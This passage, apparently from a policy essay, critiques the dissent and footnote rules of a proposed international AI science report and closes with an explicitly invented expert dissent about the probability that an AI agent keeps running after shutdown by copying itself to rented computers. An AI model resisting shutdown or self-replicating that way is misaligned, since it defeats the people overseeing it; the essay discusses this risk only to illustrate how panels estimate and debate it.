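| Body | Members | Role in the annual report | Right to dissent |
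|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 member states | Approves it, and can change the wording, by two-thirds | Any state can add a footnote |
| Expert Committee | 15–20 experts without ties to industry or government | Drafts it by consensus | None, but the report should include "all credible positions" |
| Four working groups | 15–20 experts each | Write the reports that it draws on | None, but the same norm applies |
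| Industry council and civil society council | Number not given | Comment on drafts | A footnote, if all of that council's members agree |

The scheme's main attraction is speed. The experts' text stands unless two-thirds of the states vote to change it, so one government can't delay or weaken the report, as it can under the IPCC's consensus rule. A government that disagrees can add a footnote while the others proceed. Morse and her co-authors compare this footnote to a reservation, which lets a state accept a treaty but exempt itself from part of it.

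The comparison to treaty reservations is a little misleading, because a reservation changes what a state has promised to do, while a footnote can't change whether a finding is true. The proposal also doesn't require states to give reasons, so forty states could each add "does not accept this paragraph" and turn the annual report into a list of diplomatic positions.

A more serious problem is that 27 of the 40 states could rewrite a finding over the objections of every scientist who worked on it, and the scientists would have no footnote to record their dissent. They could resign or go to a newspaper. De Pryck notes that the IPCC generally can't change a statement without its authors' consent unless it is willing to face severe criticism. The prospect of such criticism would presumably restrain the states here too, but only if outsiders knew about the change.

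Disagreement among the experts could also go unreported. The norm of including all credible positions is a good one, but the committee decides by consensus. An expert whose view the others don't find credible therefore has to hold up the report or give way, and she can't record that they left her view out.

Unanimity is a high bar for the industry and civil society councils. Suppose that a council has 15 members and each has a 95% chance of supporting a particular footnote, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 support it is

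0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

so more than half of such footnotes would fail despite overwhelming support. That may be deliberate, since it stops any one company from using the report to advertise its opinions. But it also lets any one company block a warning from its competitors.

Two changes would fix most of this. Every expert should have the same right to a footnote as every state, with reasons required from both, and the report should mark each sentence that the states rewrote. Pouget, Trager and 22 co-authors had earlier suggested a bigger change: one UN report that states help to shape, and a separate annual report on advanced AI led mainly by independent scientists. Political reservations would then belong in the first report. The panel that the UN set up has no council of states, so its scientists don't face a two-thirds vote, but they still have no published right to a footnote. Tucker and colleagues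 have asked the panel to explain what happens to minority positions, and a footnote rule like the one proposed here would do that.

### An illustration: one page on loss of control

Everything in this example is invented. A panel of 20 has estimated the chance that, within five years, an AI agent will keep running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down. The summary gives the chance as about 2% and adds that one member puts it at 8% and explains why on page 88. That page reads as follows.

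> **Dissent by Ruth Halvorsen, university researcher in computer security.** I disagree with Finding 7 on page 41, which puts the chance at about 2%. The finding relies on 600 tests in which no agent kept running after a shutdown. I accept the results, but in 540 of the tests the agent could not reach any outside computer to copy itself to, so only the other 60 are very informative. No cases in 60 tests is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1 in 20. I estimate 8%. I think there is a 40% chance that, within five years, companies will routinely let agents rent computers without asking anyone. If they do, I think there is a 20% chance that at least one agent will keep running for a week, and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If they don't, I treat the risk as negligible. I could easily be wrong by a factor of three. I would accept the majority's figure if the firms that rent out computers could find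 and cut off a test agent within a day in unannounced drills. I would go above 20% if an agent kept running for even a day after a real attempt to shut it down. **Reply by the other 19 members.** Dr Halvorsen is right about the 60 tests, and we have added the number to page 41. We also accept her 40%. But we put her second figure at 5%, which gives 2% overall, because rental firms cut off the agent within six hours in all four drills so far. **Answer by Ruth Halvorsen.** The firms knew the dates of all four drills in advance.

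The two sides' estimates initially differed by a factor of four. By the end, they disagreed only about how quickly rental firms could cut off an agent without warning. A minister who reads the page can ask for an unannounced drill to test this, rather than having to decide which expert to trust.

Real disputes will rarely be this tidy, since members may disagree about every step. Someone with only a vague worry may also make up a figure like 20% to look rigorous. The rules should let a dissenter give a range or explain why she won't give a number.

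A dissent about scope would need a different first paragraph. Another member of this panel might object that Finding 7 covers only agents that a developer tries to shut down, and that a company might choose to leave an agent running because it makes money. She could accept the 2% figure and still think the panel had missed the larger risk.
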